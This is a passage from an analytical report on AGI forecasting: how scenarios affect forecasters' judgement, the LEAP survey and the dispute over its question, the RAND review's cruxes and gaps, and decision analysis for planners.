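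The exercises affected "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, more than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. They therefore did the most harm to the experts who were generally better forecasters and already considered plenty of possibilities. Tetlock did find that the method helped when experts applied it to the past. Imagining how history could have gone differently reduced their hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that one had expected what happened.

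### Studies that found benefits

Paul Schoemaker, who had worked on scenario planning at Shell, reported more encouraging experiments in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). Business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities before and after working with scenarios, and their ranges became wider. Wider ranges are an improvement for people who are overconfident, as most are. If someone's 90 per cent ranges contain the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, and their errors follow a normal distribution, widening every range by half raises that to 79 per cent. The same change would take someone whose ranges were already right 90 per cent of the time to almost 99 per cent, making them underconfident.

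In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared management students who used scenario planning with students who used conventional strategy tools. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. It also improved the quality of the students' decisions.

These results are compatible with Tetlock's because the studies measured different things. Someone can become less overconfident about next year's oil price, and less easily swayed by wording, and still give four mutually exclusive futures probabilities that total 150 per cent. Schoemaker found wider ranges, and Meissner and Wulf found better decisions, but neither result shows that scenarios make forecasts of events more accurate.

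The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, came closer to testing accuracy. It randomly assigned forecasters to training in probability, training in scenarios or no training, and then scored their forecasts of real events. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that the probability training helped more than the scenario training. The scenario training also warned forecasters against letting probabilities add up to more than one, so it was a corrected version of the method that had failed in Tetlock's earlier experiments.

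### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The most widely used AI scenarios in forecasting surveys are three short descriptions of what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel introduced them in mid-2025, and Karger and colleagues used them again in their study of AI and the economy.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Automated laboratories make quick but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
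| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any American home as fast as most people | Do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

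The scenarios describe what AI can do rather than how widely it is used. An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional's salary for the same working time. Respondents choose the scenario that fits best overall, since AI might follow the slow scenario in robotics and the rapid one in software.

### The dispute over the panel's question

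The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the progress that had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a forum commenter, noticed the difference, and titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

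Two people can both answer 30 per cent while holding very different views. One might think that rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance, and that the whole panel will recognise it if it comes. The other might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 30 per cent of the panel to mistake it for rapid progress.

The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. The first person expects the share to be either 100 per cent or zero, with zero more likely. Their best answer is the average, 30 per cent, if the penalty is the square of the error, but zero if the penalty is the size of the error. The panel's rule uses squared errors, but titotal doubts that many people worked this out partway through a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster later admitted to answering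 a different question from the one asked.

The institute corrected the wording of its report to state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the question, arguing that the organisers can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress "really" was rapid. It also pointed out that its main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of many. Both points are fair, but different respondents may have answered different questions, and correcting the report cannot fix that. titotal proposes asking for the plain probability as well as something the organisers can score.

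Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. Respondents could not choose a future in which AI hardly improves, and seeing three impressive futures might have led them to expect more progress. Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining all the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

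One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Later evidence supports those respondents on software. Completing half of all eight-hour jobs is similar to having a 50 per cent time horizon of eight hours, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already above that in early 2026, although METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work. The objection about robots is still fair. Because the slower option is missing, anyone who forecasts the economy "under slow progress" may also be picturing either the scenario as written or a world in which AI has stalled, and the reply does not address this ambiguity.

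### Economic forecasts under each scenario

Karger and colleagues changed the question to ask for the probability that each scenario would be a future panel's most common choice. The answers are then probabilities, although they still depend on whether the panel judges correctly. They also told respondents what LEAP's experts had answered in 2025, but those answers were shares of a vote, so they were a confusing guide to estimating a probability.

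Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the invited experts completed it. The economists on average gave slow progress a probability of 39 per cent, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. They then forecast the American economy under each scenario and once more with everything taken into account. Their median forecasts were:

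| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Everything considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth in output per hour worked, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Annual growth in output per hour worked, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

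The economists expected unemployment to hardly change, but it includes only people who are looking for work. They expected a larger effect on the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. That rate was about 62 per cent at the time of the survey, and they expected it to fall by 2050 to 59.2 per cent under slow progress and 55 per cent under rapid progress. In a population of 270 million, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million workers, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs.

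That figure has two limitations. The economists who took part were more junior and more often European than those invited, and when the researchers gave extra weight to the under-represented groups, the 2050 participation forecast under rapid progress fell from 58 to 55 per cent. The researchers also caution that a world with rapid AI progress would differ from one with slow progress in other ways, so the gap between the scenarios is not purely the effect of AI.

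Economists expected annual growth of 3.5 per cent in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid by 2030, while superforecasters expected 4 per cent and the AI specialists 5.3 per cent. No group's median came near the 30 per cent a year that some writers on transformative AI have considered possible. Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies take decades to spread through an economy. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The survey's forecasting page prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have kept everyone's answers closer to those rates.

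Karger and colleagues divided the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into three parts. The difference between the rapid-progress scenario and the other two combined accounted for only about 5 per cent. Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario accounted for about 79 per cent, and disagreement between economists about what would happen within a scenario accounted for 16 per cent. Knowing whether AI progress would be rapid would therefore leave these economists almost as unsure about growth as before, which may be the most useful result for a planner. Some of the disagreement may come from economists imagining different versions of the same scenario, though their written explanations suggest that most pictured something similar.

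The survey also gives some evidence of how well people reason with scenarios. Since the three scenarios were meant to cover every possibility, a person's overall growth forecast has to lie between the lowest and highest of their forecasts for the three scenarios. The researchers dropped answers that broke this rule. For economic growth, they kept 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the experts and superforecasters had a chance to correct their answers. Even so, around a third of the public gave forecasts that could not all be true, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that people will combine several scenarios sensibly.

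### Other forecasts that depend on a scenario

LEAP has also asked experts about the risks of AI under the slow and rapid scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08 and 1 per cent, a ratio of about 12 compared with 5 for 2100. Experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress.

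Such answers help show where people think the danger comes from. An expert who gives the same risk in both scenarios is worried about something other than the speed of AI progress before 2030. But only one of the scenarios can happen, so nobody can ever score the forecasts for the other.

Smaller projects have tried more elaborate versions. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI, which campaigns on AI risk) built a forecasting workshop around four scenarios set in 2030. It had about 20 participants, but only five or six answered a typical question, so one changed answer could noticeably move the median. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters considered what would follow if AI sped up AI research.

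In all these surveys, everyone who answered a question about a scenario had read that scenario. No survey compared these respondents with a group that forecast without reading one, so the results show what forecasters believe about the scenarios but not whether reading them helped people forecast.

### A trial that would settle the question

No published trial appears to have randomly given some readers or officials an AGI scenario, withheld it from others and then scored their judgement. The nearest experiments, on other subjects, suggest that a scenario's effect is hard to predict, and that a story can make a future more vivid without making it seem more probable. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. But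 in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomised test of messages about climate change, people who read the narratives thought society less likely to succeed in acting. They also felt worse about the future in which it failed to act and better about the one in which it succeeded.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports another experiment, in which some participants spent about six minutes co-writing a personal story where cuts to science funding had left them waiting 14 months to see a specialist. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and a third did a similar co-writing task unrelated to policy. The third group is useful because it helps separate the effect of the story from the effect of writing one. But the experiment measured how close the issue felt and whether people supported the funding, and a scenario could change both without making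 its readers better at judging what will happen.

A trial of *AI 2027* would need to measure accuracy, but simply comparing readers with non-readers could give the wrong answer, because the result would depend on how fast AI happened to progress that year. Suppose non-readers give some AI milestone a 30 per cent chance of arriving within a year, and reading the scenario raises that estimate to 50 per cent. If the milestone arrives, readers get a Brier score of 0.25 and non-readers 0.49, so the scenario seems to have improved readers' judgement. If it does not arrive, readers still score 0.25, but non-readers do better, with 0.09.

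The remedy is to test scenarios that point in opposite directions. One group would read a story of fast progress, and another an equally detailed story of slow progress. A third would read both, and a fourth would get the same facts and arguments without a story. If the slow story lowers its readers' forecasts from 30 to 10 per cent and the fast story raises its readers' forecasts from 30 to 50 per cent, the two groups' average score is 0.04 worse than the score for a forecast of 30 per cent, whether or not the milestone arrives. If the two groups that read one story together scored better than the fourth group, the stories would have given readers useful information beyond a reason to raise or lower their forecasts.

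Organisers should also ask for the probabilities of several mutually exclusive outcomes, on separate pages, and add them up. The totals would show whether reading both stories causes the error Tetlock found. Organisers would need about 400 people in each group to detect a difference in accuracy of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but useful.

Officials are harder to recruit in such numbers, and the quality of their decisions matters more than their Brier scores. They could read the same material and then divide a fixed budget between, for example, monitoring AI companies, defending against cyberattacks and retraining workers. Judges who did not know what each official had read would assess how well each plan would work in futures the officials had not seen. With 50 officials in each group, the trial could reliably detect only an effect larger than half a standard deviation,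 which is a large effect. The judges could assess the budgets within days, while the forecasts would take a year to score.

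## What reviews of AGI forecasting find missing

No one has run a proper trial of scenarios, and reviews of AGI forecasting find several other gaps in the evidence. In the most recent broad review, written for RAND, Sarma and colleagues asked how to combine forecasts that rest on different definitions and assumptions, and how reliable each method is. They also asked how decision-makers should act when experts disagree even about whether AGI is feasible with current approaches, and what research would make forecasts more useful. They endorsed no date or scenario.

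### How RAND produced its review

Sarma and colleagues state that their report is not a systematic review. Researchers doing a systematic review set their search terms and inclusion criteria in advance, so readers can check what they left out. Such a search is difficult for AGI forecasting because most of the work appears on blogs, forums and forecasting sites rather than in indexed journals. The RAND team relied on its own knowledge of the field, which makes omissions hard to spot. For example, the team counts technology companies' spending on AI as a sign of what the market expects, but leaves out the research on bond yields, which gives much less support to early AGI dates.

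Language models wrote most of the text between October and December 2025. The lead researcher supplied outlines. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 produced drafts, which the human authors corrected over dozens of exchanges. The drafts cited papers that did not exist, misattributed quotations, merged distinct concepts and overstated the confidence expressed in sources. In a final pass, each author independently checked every reference.

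The report says that no pattern of errors appeared to push the analysis in one direction, but it describes no formal test for one. The analysis used AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A second team could have rated the same evidence without AI and compared the results.

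At least one confusion between concepts remained in the RAND report after the checks. Its summary defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines outperforming humans at every task, which is close to the wording in the survey by Grace and colleagues but omits the condition that the machines also be cheaper. Later, the report defines HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a definition that comes from Müller and Bostrom's poll. It then presents the Grace survey's 69-year gap as the gap between this easier milestone and full automation of labour. The mistake makes the gap look less puzzling than it is, because anyone would expect machines to master most professions before all of them.

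It also affects the review's account of the trend, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a consistent shift towards earlier dates: mid-century in Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in 2023. But the first step was towards a later date, probably because the milestone had become harder. The sharp shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is unaffected, since the question stayed the same.

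### Three disputes behind the dates

The RAND review traces disagreement about timelines to three questions, which it calls cruxes. The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by training existing kinds of model with more compute and data, or will need a fundamentally new approach. People who think scaling is enough point out that scaling laws have held across several orders of magnitude. Their opponents argue that current systems do not understand cause and effect, and that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. In the strongest version of this view, current systems also could not invent the architecture that would replace them.

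Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence would come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the useful test is whether the resulting models do well on problems unlike those in their training data. AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics count against the claim that AI cannot make conceptual leaps. They are weaker evidence that AI could design a new kind of AI, because a proof is much easier to check than a research idea.

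The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. Economists sometimes describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology brings little measurable benefit at first because firms must spend years reorganising around it. A study of Denmark found hardly any effect of AI on the labour market up to early 2024. This does not settle the dispute, because it was predicted both by people who expect slow diffusion and by people who think today's AI is in the flat part of the curve. The RAND authors suspect that nobody can resolve this crux until much more capable systems meet real obstacles to adoption.

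The takeoff crux is how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. The two measures can give different results, since AI could become superhuman inside a laboratory within weeks while the economy barely changed. Some researchers expect neither kind of acceleration, and think that even after AI research is fully automated, superintelligence could take a decade or more because of shortages of hardware, data or ideas.

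Data on AI's contribution to AI research would help most here, but the RAND paper cautions that a rising share of automated work would not by itself show that takeoff had begun. If ideas are getting harder to find, companies may need more automation just to maintain their usual pace. METR's later assessment of Anthropic is valuable partly because METR estimated the pace of progress as well as the amount of automation.

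A table groups the answers into four typical positions. Scaling maximalists expect AGI by the early 2030s. One group of "paradigm shift advocates" expects it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and a more sceptical group expects it in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for AGI but expect its economic effects to come slowly. Two main answers on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff give 12 possible combinations, so the table leaves out most of them. One omitted combination, a long wait for a new paradigm followed by a very fast takeoff, deserves a place because existing trends would give little warning of it.

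### Which signals the review trusts

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | High | Compute is necessary for AGI but may not be enough |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
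| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | The laws may fail for new architectures or training methods |
| Specific AGI dates | Low | Forecasters have no track record on AGI |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

Changes in forecasts can be more reliable than the forecasts themselves. If a survey's dates are always ten years too late, the change from one round to the next can still be accurate. The ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, and the authors say that they do not measure how well it predicts a particular date.

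### Whether the methods are independent

The high rating for earlier dates depends on the claim, which the RAND authors repeat throughout the report, that several independent methods have moved in the same direction. Suppose *n* methods have errors of the same typical size *s*, and the correlation between any two of those errors is *c*. The typical error of their average is then

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × c)

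If four methods are each typically wrong by ten years, their average is typically wrong by five years when their errors are unrelated, but by 9.2 years when their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding more methods with the same typical error and correlation could not bring the average's error below 8.9 years.

Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Surveys, forecasting sites and modellers all reacted to the same events, such as the release of ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project fed METR's time horizons into its models, and RAND then counts both the measurements and the models as evidence. Some people also contributed to more than one source. Ajeya Cotra built the Biological Anchors model, published a separate personal forecast based on it and now works at METR. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped build its timelines model and,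 at the time of publication, ranked first on the leaderboard of RAND's own forecasting platform.

As further support, Sarma and colleagues cite an "independent European policy assessment" that considers AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) is that assessment, and RAND published it jointly with the Centre for Future Generations. The report bases this window on capability trends and expert surveys, which the RAND review also uses. The agreement shows that another team read the evidence in a similar way, but it adds no new evidence about when AGI will arrive.

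Resolved forecasts also suggest that the methods share errors. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the Biological Anchors model all underestimated important parts of AI progress. The shift towards earlier dates could still be correct, since the news they all reacted to may have been informative. But when four methods react to the same event, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasts.

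The RAND report acknowledges this problem elsewhere, noting that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. It calls for competing models partly to find out whether the agreement comes from "shared blind spots". It also recommends Tom Davidson's calculation from decades of failed attempts to build AGI as a check, because it relies on different evidence. In Epoch AI's summary, that calculation gives a median after 2100, so the agreement on earlier dates is strongest among methods that draw on recent progress.

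### What the field lacks

The most basic gap is that nobody can score a forecast of AGI's date, because AGI has not arrived. Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 old predictions found that experts' forecasts closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier failed predictions. Sarma and colleagues add that there is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology or superforecasters' skill at forecasting deserves more weight for AGI.

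One proposal is to hold forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and give the most accurate forecasters more weight on long-range questions. The tournaments would be useful, but the weighting may achieve little, since forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-range views in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The lack of independent testing is easier to fix. Small teams build the influential models, and other researchers have criticised them but not systematically reproduced their results or searched their code for errors. Such work can expose mistakes, as when titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model led its developers to correct it and move its dates. The RAND report calls for funders to pay for replications, rival models, a shared list of every model's assumptions and "red teams" that look for conditions under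 which a forecast would fail.

Forecasters also depend on the companies they study. The RAND paper cites OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and a 2025 case in which Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that it had tuned for conversation and that differed substantially from the released model. Companies also hold the best data on how far AI has automated AI research. The paper suggests that companies record, in a standard format, how many experiments AI agents run, how long these last, how often they fail and what share of the code AI writes. They could keep these records private for now and share them with regulators later.

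The remaining parts of the agenda are new tests to replace benchmarks that stop being useful, and models that connect AI's abilities to its economic effects. Even the first step in making that connection is hard, because a system that solves coding problems may be much less useful in a large codebase that many people maintain. The proposed work includes collecting data on how deeply firms use AI and modeling each industry's obstacles separately.

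The agenda does not rank these projects or estimate their costs. It acknowledges that they cannot all be important at once, because they reflect incompatible beliefs about AI, and that most would come too late under the shortest timelines. Yet it also describes the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 as having "limited operational consequence", which is odd because three extra years could decide whether a new testing institute has any results before AGI arrives.

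### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

An AGI forecast can change the date it predicts. An early date may attract money and talent, which brings AGI closer, or it may alarm governments into slowing development. In a simple model of this effect,

actual wait = w + b × (f − w)

where *w* is how long AGI would take if nobody published a forecast, *f* is the wait that forecasters predict, and *b* is the strength of people's reaction. Suppose *w* is 20 years and forecasters predict ten. If *b* is 0.4, the forecast speeds up investment and AGI arrives after 16 years. If *b* is −0.4, regulation delays it until year 24. If *b* is 1, AGI arrives after exactly ten years, and would have arrived on time for any other forecast as well.

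This makes forecasts harder to score. In the first case, the forecasters appear to be wrong by six years, although they misjudged the original course of events by ten. In the second, they appear to be wrong by 14 years, partly because people took them seriously. Forecasts that assume no government intervention avoid the second problem.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND use Moore's Law as their main example. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of transistors on a chip became a target for the whole industry, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A company that fell behind that target expected to lose to its competitors. An AGI date is a less practical target, because an engineer cannot work out from it how good next year's product must be. Scaling laws and METR's time horizons are closer to Moore's Law in this respect. Sarma and colleagues do not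 estimate how much any AGI forecast has changed investment or policy, so even the sign of *b* is uncertain.

The evidence behind a forecast can influence events too. If Anthropic was right that the findings it redacted from METR's assessment could speed up its rivals, publishing the data that forecasters need could also bring AGI sooner. Sharing the data only with regulators or trusted evaluators would reduce that risk.

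### Scenarios and the missing stagnation case

The RAND report has "scenario analysis" in its title but mostly describes scenarios. A short part of the appendix summarises *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* and mentions the dispute over whether a chain of plausible steps can make an implausible story. The report does not grade the scenarios' predictions for specific dates or examine whether reading the scenarios improves judgement. It recommends testing strategies against its typical positions, but does not work out how a particular policy would perform under each one. None of the five parts of its research agenda is about testing scenarios.

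The closest they come to a test is RAND's own series of AGI exercises. Sarma and colleagues write that the exercises "demonstrated" how players' advice depended on their definition of AGI and on the time they thought they had. That word is too strong, because the players Predd and colleagues observed already held their definitions before the exercises. There is also no standard method to test. The Centre for Future Generations cites a literature review by Neels, which found that foresight for technology governance lacks standardised frameworks and often uses whatever approach seems practical.

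The RAND report deliberately omits a scenario in which AI progress stalls for a long time. It accepts that this could happen but largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue. It therefore recommends some investments as valuable in every scenario without testing them against a long stall, when a government would be most tempted to cancel them. The report's sceptical position partly fills this gap because it allows for deep learning to reach its limits, but it does not cover a financial crash, which could stop progress while the technology still had room to improve.

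A crash would also affect the top two signals in the robustness table. Companies pay for compute with the capital they raise, so both signals could fall together and should not count as independent evidence that progress will continue.

The report's examples of events that should make planners think again have a similar bias. The two examples are AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research, and either would cast doubt on late dates. The report does recommend watching whether capabilities keep improving as training runs get more expensive, which could reveal a slowdown, but it gives no example of a result that should make planners abandon an early date.

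### Findings that later evidence has overtaken

The RAND report was updated until February 2026, but some of it was out of date within months. Its table of indicators rates AI well below expert level on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar visual puzzles. By September, AI had scored 94 per cent on FrontierMath. The ARC-AGI-2 rating was already hard to reconcile with another chapter of the report, which gives a score of about 85 per cent.

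The paper illustrates how much experts disagree with forecasts of whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The top quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and the bottom quarter at 30 per cent or less. OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 settled the question as a yes, 14 years early. A forecast of 81 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 30 per cent gets 0.49, although a single question is little evidence of who is generally more accurate.

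Another forecast in the report did well. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had drawn a straight line through AI's scores on ForecastBench and predicted that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, within that interval, the institute announced that AI had probably matched them.

The report also relies on a METR experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. METR's later study found a small speed-up, and its assessment of Anthropic suggests a much larger effect on research. The claim that central estimates from several methods cluster in the 2030s also now looks weaker. LEAP's experts have since given a median of 2050 for AGI, while the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Although these forecasts concern different milestones, they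 hardly suggest that opinion is converging.

### What earlier reviews found

Seven years before the RAND report, Gruetzemacher's *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) argued that the field relied too heavily on expert surveys and that a predicted date alone was of little use. It proposed combining measured trends, expert judgement and scenarios in a map of the technologies that might lead to transformative AI. Forecasters would estimate dates for the nearest technologies, experts would judge which later ones depended on them, and a computer would simulate many possible paths of development.

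For example, suppose a technology needs two earlier ones, each equally likely to take two years or six, and so four on average. If the two are independent, there is a three in four chance that at least one takes six years, so the average wait for both is five years. If they always arrive together, the average wait is four years. Such a map therefore also depends on judging correctly whether its parts are independent.

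The method needs many experts and a skilled team to run it, as Gruetzemacher acknowledged. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, noted that nobody had yet demonstrated it in practice. For that agenda they used a Delphi study to find out what specialists thought the field should do next. Of 32 people invited, 15 proposed questions and methods, and 12 of those then scored the proposals from 1 to 5:

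| Question or method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How best to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Methods that combine statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Which AI development scenarios are most probable | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
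| Observing AI laboratories from the inside | 3.84 | 3.03 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |

Small differences in the table mean little because many participants skipped items. Six people scored the importance of extrapolation and nine scored that of scenario analysis. The gap of 0.48 between the two is about as large as its standard error, so another panel could easily have reversed the order. The participants considered scenario analysis quite feasible, but thought it would be hard to find out which scenarios were most probable. The organisers mistakenly left the question "What are the most important forecasting targets?" off the scoring form. Many later disputes about AGI dates begin with that question.

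Epoch AI's 2023 literature review made forecasts easier to compare by converting each into the chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. It covered five models and five judgement-based forecasts, and staff weighted each by how trustworthy they considered it. Among the models, Biological Anchors received half the total weight and Davidson's calculation received 28 per cent, so reports from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, received more than three quarters of it. One staff member gave Biological Anchors a weight of 0.42 and another gave it 0.83.

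The weighted models had a combined median of 2089, and the judgement-based forecasts had one of 2045. The medians differ partly because Epoch AI's staff averaged the models' probabilities but took the geometric mean of the odds for the judgement-based forecasts. Epoch AI warned that the choice of averaging method mattered more than the weights. The groups also overlapped, because the judgement-based forecasts included Cotra's personal forecast and one by the writer Holden Karnofsky, who had drawn on several of the models. The staff based the weights on their own opinions of reliability because there was no AGI track record to use.

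### Which gaps have narrowed

The same complaints recur across the reviews, but forecasters have made progress on some of them:

| Gap | 2019–20 | 2023 | RAND, 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | Top research priority | Staff opinion used instead | None for AGI | Many for nearer milestones, none for AGI |
| Independent tests of models | Few models to test | Results compared | No systematic replication | Individual critics have found errors |
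| Consistent definitions | Targets poorly defined | Warning that targets differ | Same warning, with two definitions confused | Little change |
| Access to companies' data | Important but hard | Not discussed | Most useful data is private | One company examined, with redactions |
| Tests of scenarios | Likely scenarios hard to identify | Not covered | Scenarios described | Some predictions graded, no trial with readers |

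The 2020 panel was right to put validation first but misjudged how it would happen. It gave forecasting tournaments one of the lowest scores for importance, yet they and similar contests have since supplied much of the evidence on how accurate forecasts about AI are. The panel also doubted that outsiders could observe AI laboratories from within, which METR has since done at Anthropic.

Definitions have improved least, although they should be among the easiest problems to fix. LEAP, Metaculus and the survey of AI researchers could each add an identical question about AGI. Any remaining difference between their forecast dates would then come from the forecasters or the method rather than the wording.

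## How AGI forecasts are used in planning

Governments and companies have to plan before forecasters agree about AGI. Many of their decisions would be the same whichever forecaster turned out to be right, and a forecast matters only for the decisions that a different forecast would change.

### When a forecast should change a decision

Suppose that preparing for AGI costs 10 units whether AGI arrives early or late, and that being unprepared leads to a loss of 100 units if it arrives early and no loss if it arrives late. If the probability of early arrival is *p*, the expected loss from not preparing is 100*p*, so preparing is better when *p* is above 10 per cent. A planner whose estimate rises from 5 to 15 per cent should therefore start preparing. A larger rise, from 30 to 60 per cent, would not change the decision, because preparing was already the better choice at 30 per cent.

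The probability at which a planner should prepare for early AGI depends on how much they stand to lose from it. Someone who would lose only 20 units should not prepare until the probability passes 50 per cent. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still choose differently.

The example also gives an upper limit on the value of a better forecast. If the probability of early AGI is 30 per cent, the planner spends 10 on preparation. With a perfect forecast, they would prepare only when AGI was coming early, at an average cost of 3, so a better forecast is worth at most 7. At 60 per cent, it is worth at most 4, because the planner will probably need the preparation anyway.

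Preparation rarely prevents the whole loss. The threshold rises to 20 per cent if preparation prevents half the loss, and to 50 per cent if it prevents only a fifth. In the second case, the move from 30 to 60 per cent does change the decision. Very early arrival can also make preparation less effective, since a five-year programme is of little use if AGI arrives in two years. An earlier forecast may therefore be a reason to replace a slow, thorough project with a quick, crude one.

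The planner may also be able to wait. Suppose they will know in a year whether AGI is coming early, and that 5 of the 30 percentage points fall within that year. Waiting then costs 7.5 on average, 5 from being caught unprepared and 2.5 from preparing later if necessary, which is less than the 10 it costs to prepare now. If 10 of the 30 points fall within the year, waiting costs 12 and the planner should start at once, although the overall chance of early arrival is the same. A median date or a single probability would not show this difference. Waiting is also worthwhile only if the year brings new information. Without any, the planner would still want to prepare at the end of the year, and would have risked being caught unprepared with no benefit.

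### Robust decision making

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method for planners who cannot agree on the probabilities. They start with a proposed plan and a computer model of what it would achieve. They run the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails. Then they amend the plan and test it again. They need to judge likelihood only at the end, when they decide whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth preventing.

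The costs here extend the earlier example. A plan's "regret" is how much more it costs than the best plan for the same future. The last column shows each plan's largest regret.

| Plan | AGI early, with public warning | AGI early, no public warning | AGI late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for a warning | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Prepare partly, finish after a warning | 12 | 60 | 3 | 50 |
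| Prepare partly and monitor AI companies | 14 | 14 | 5 | 5 |

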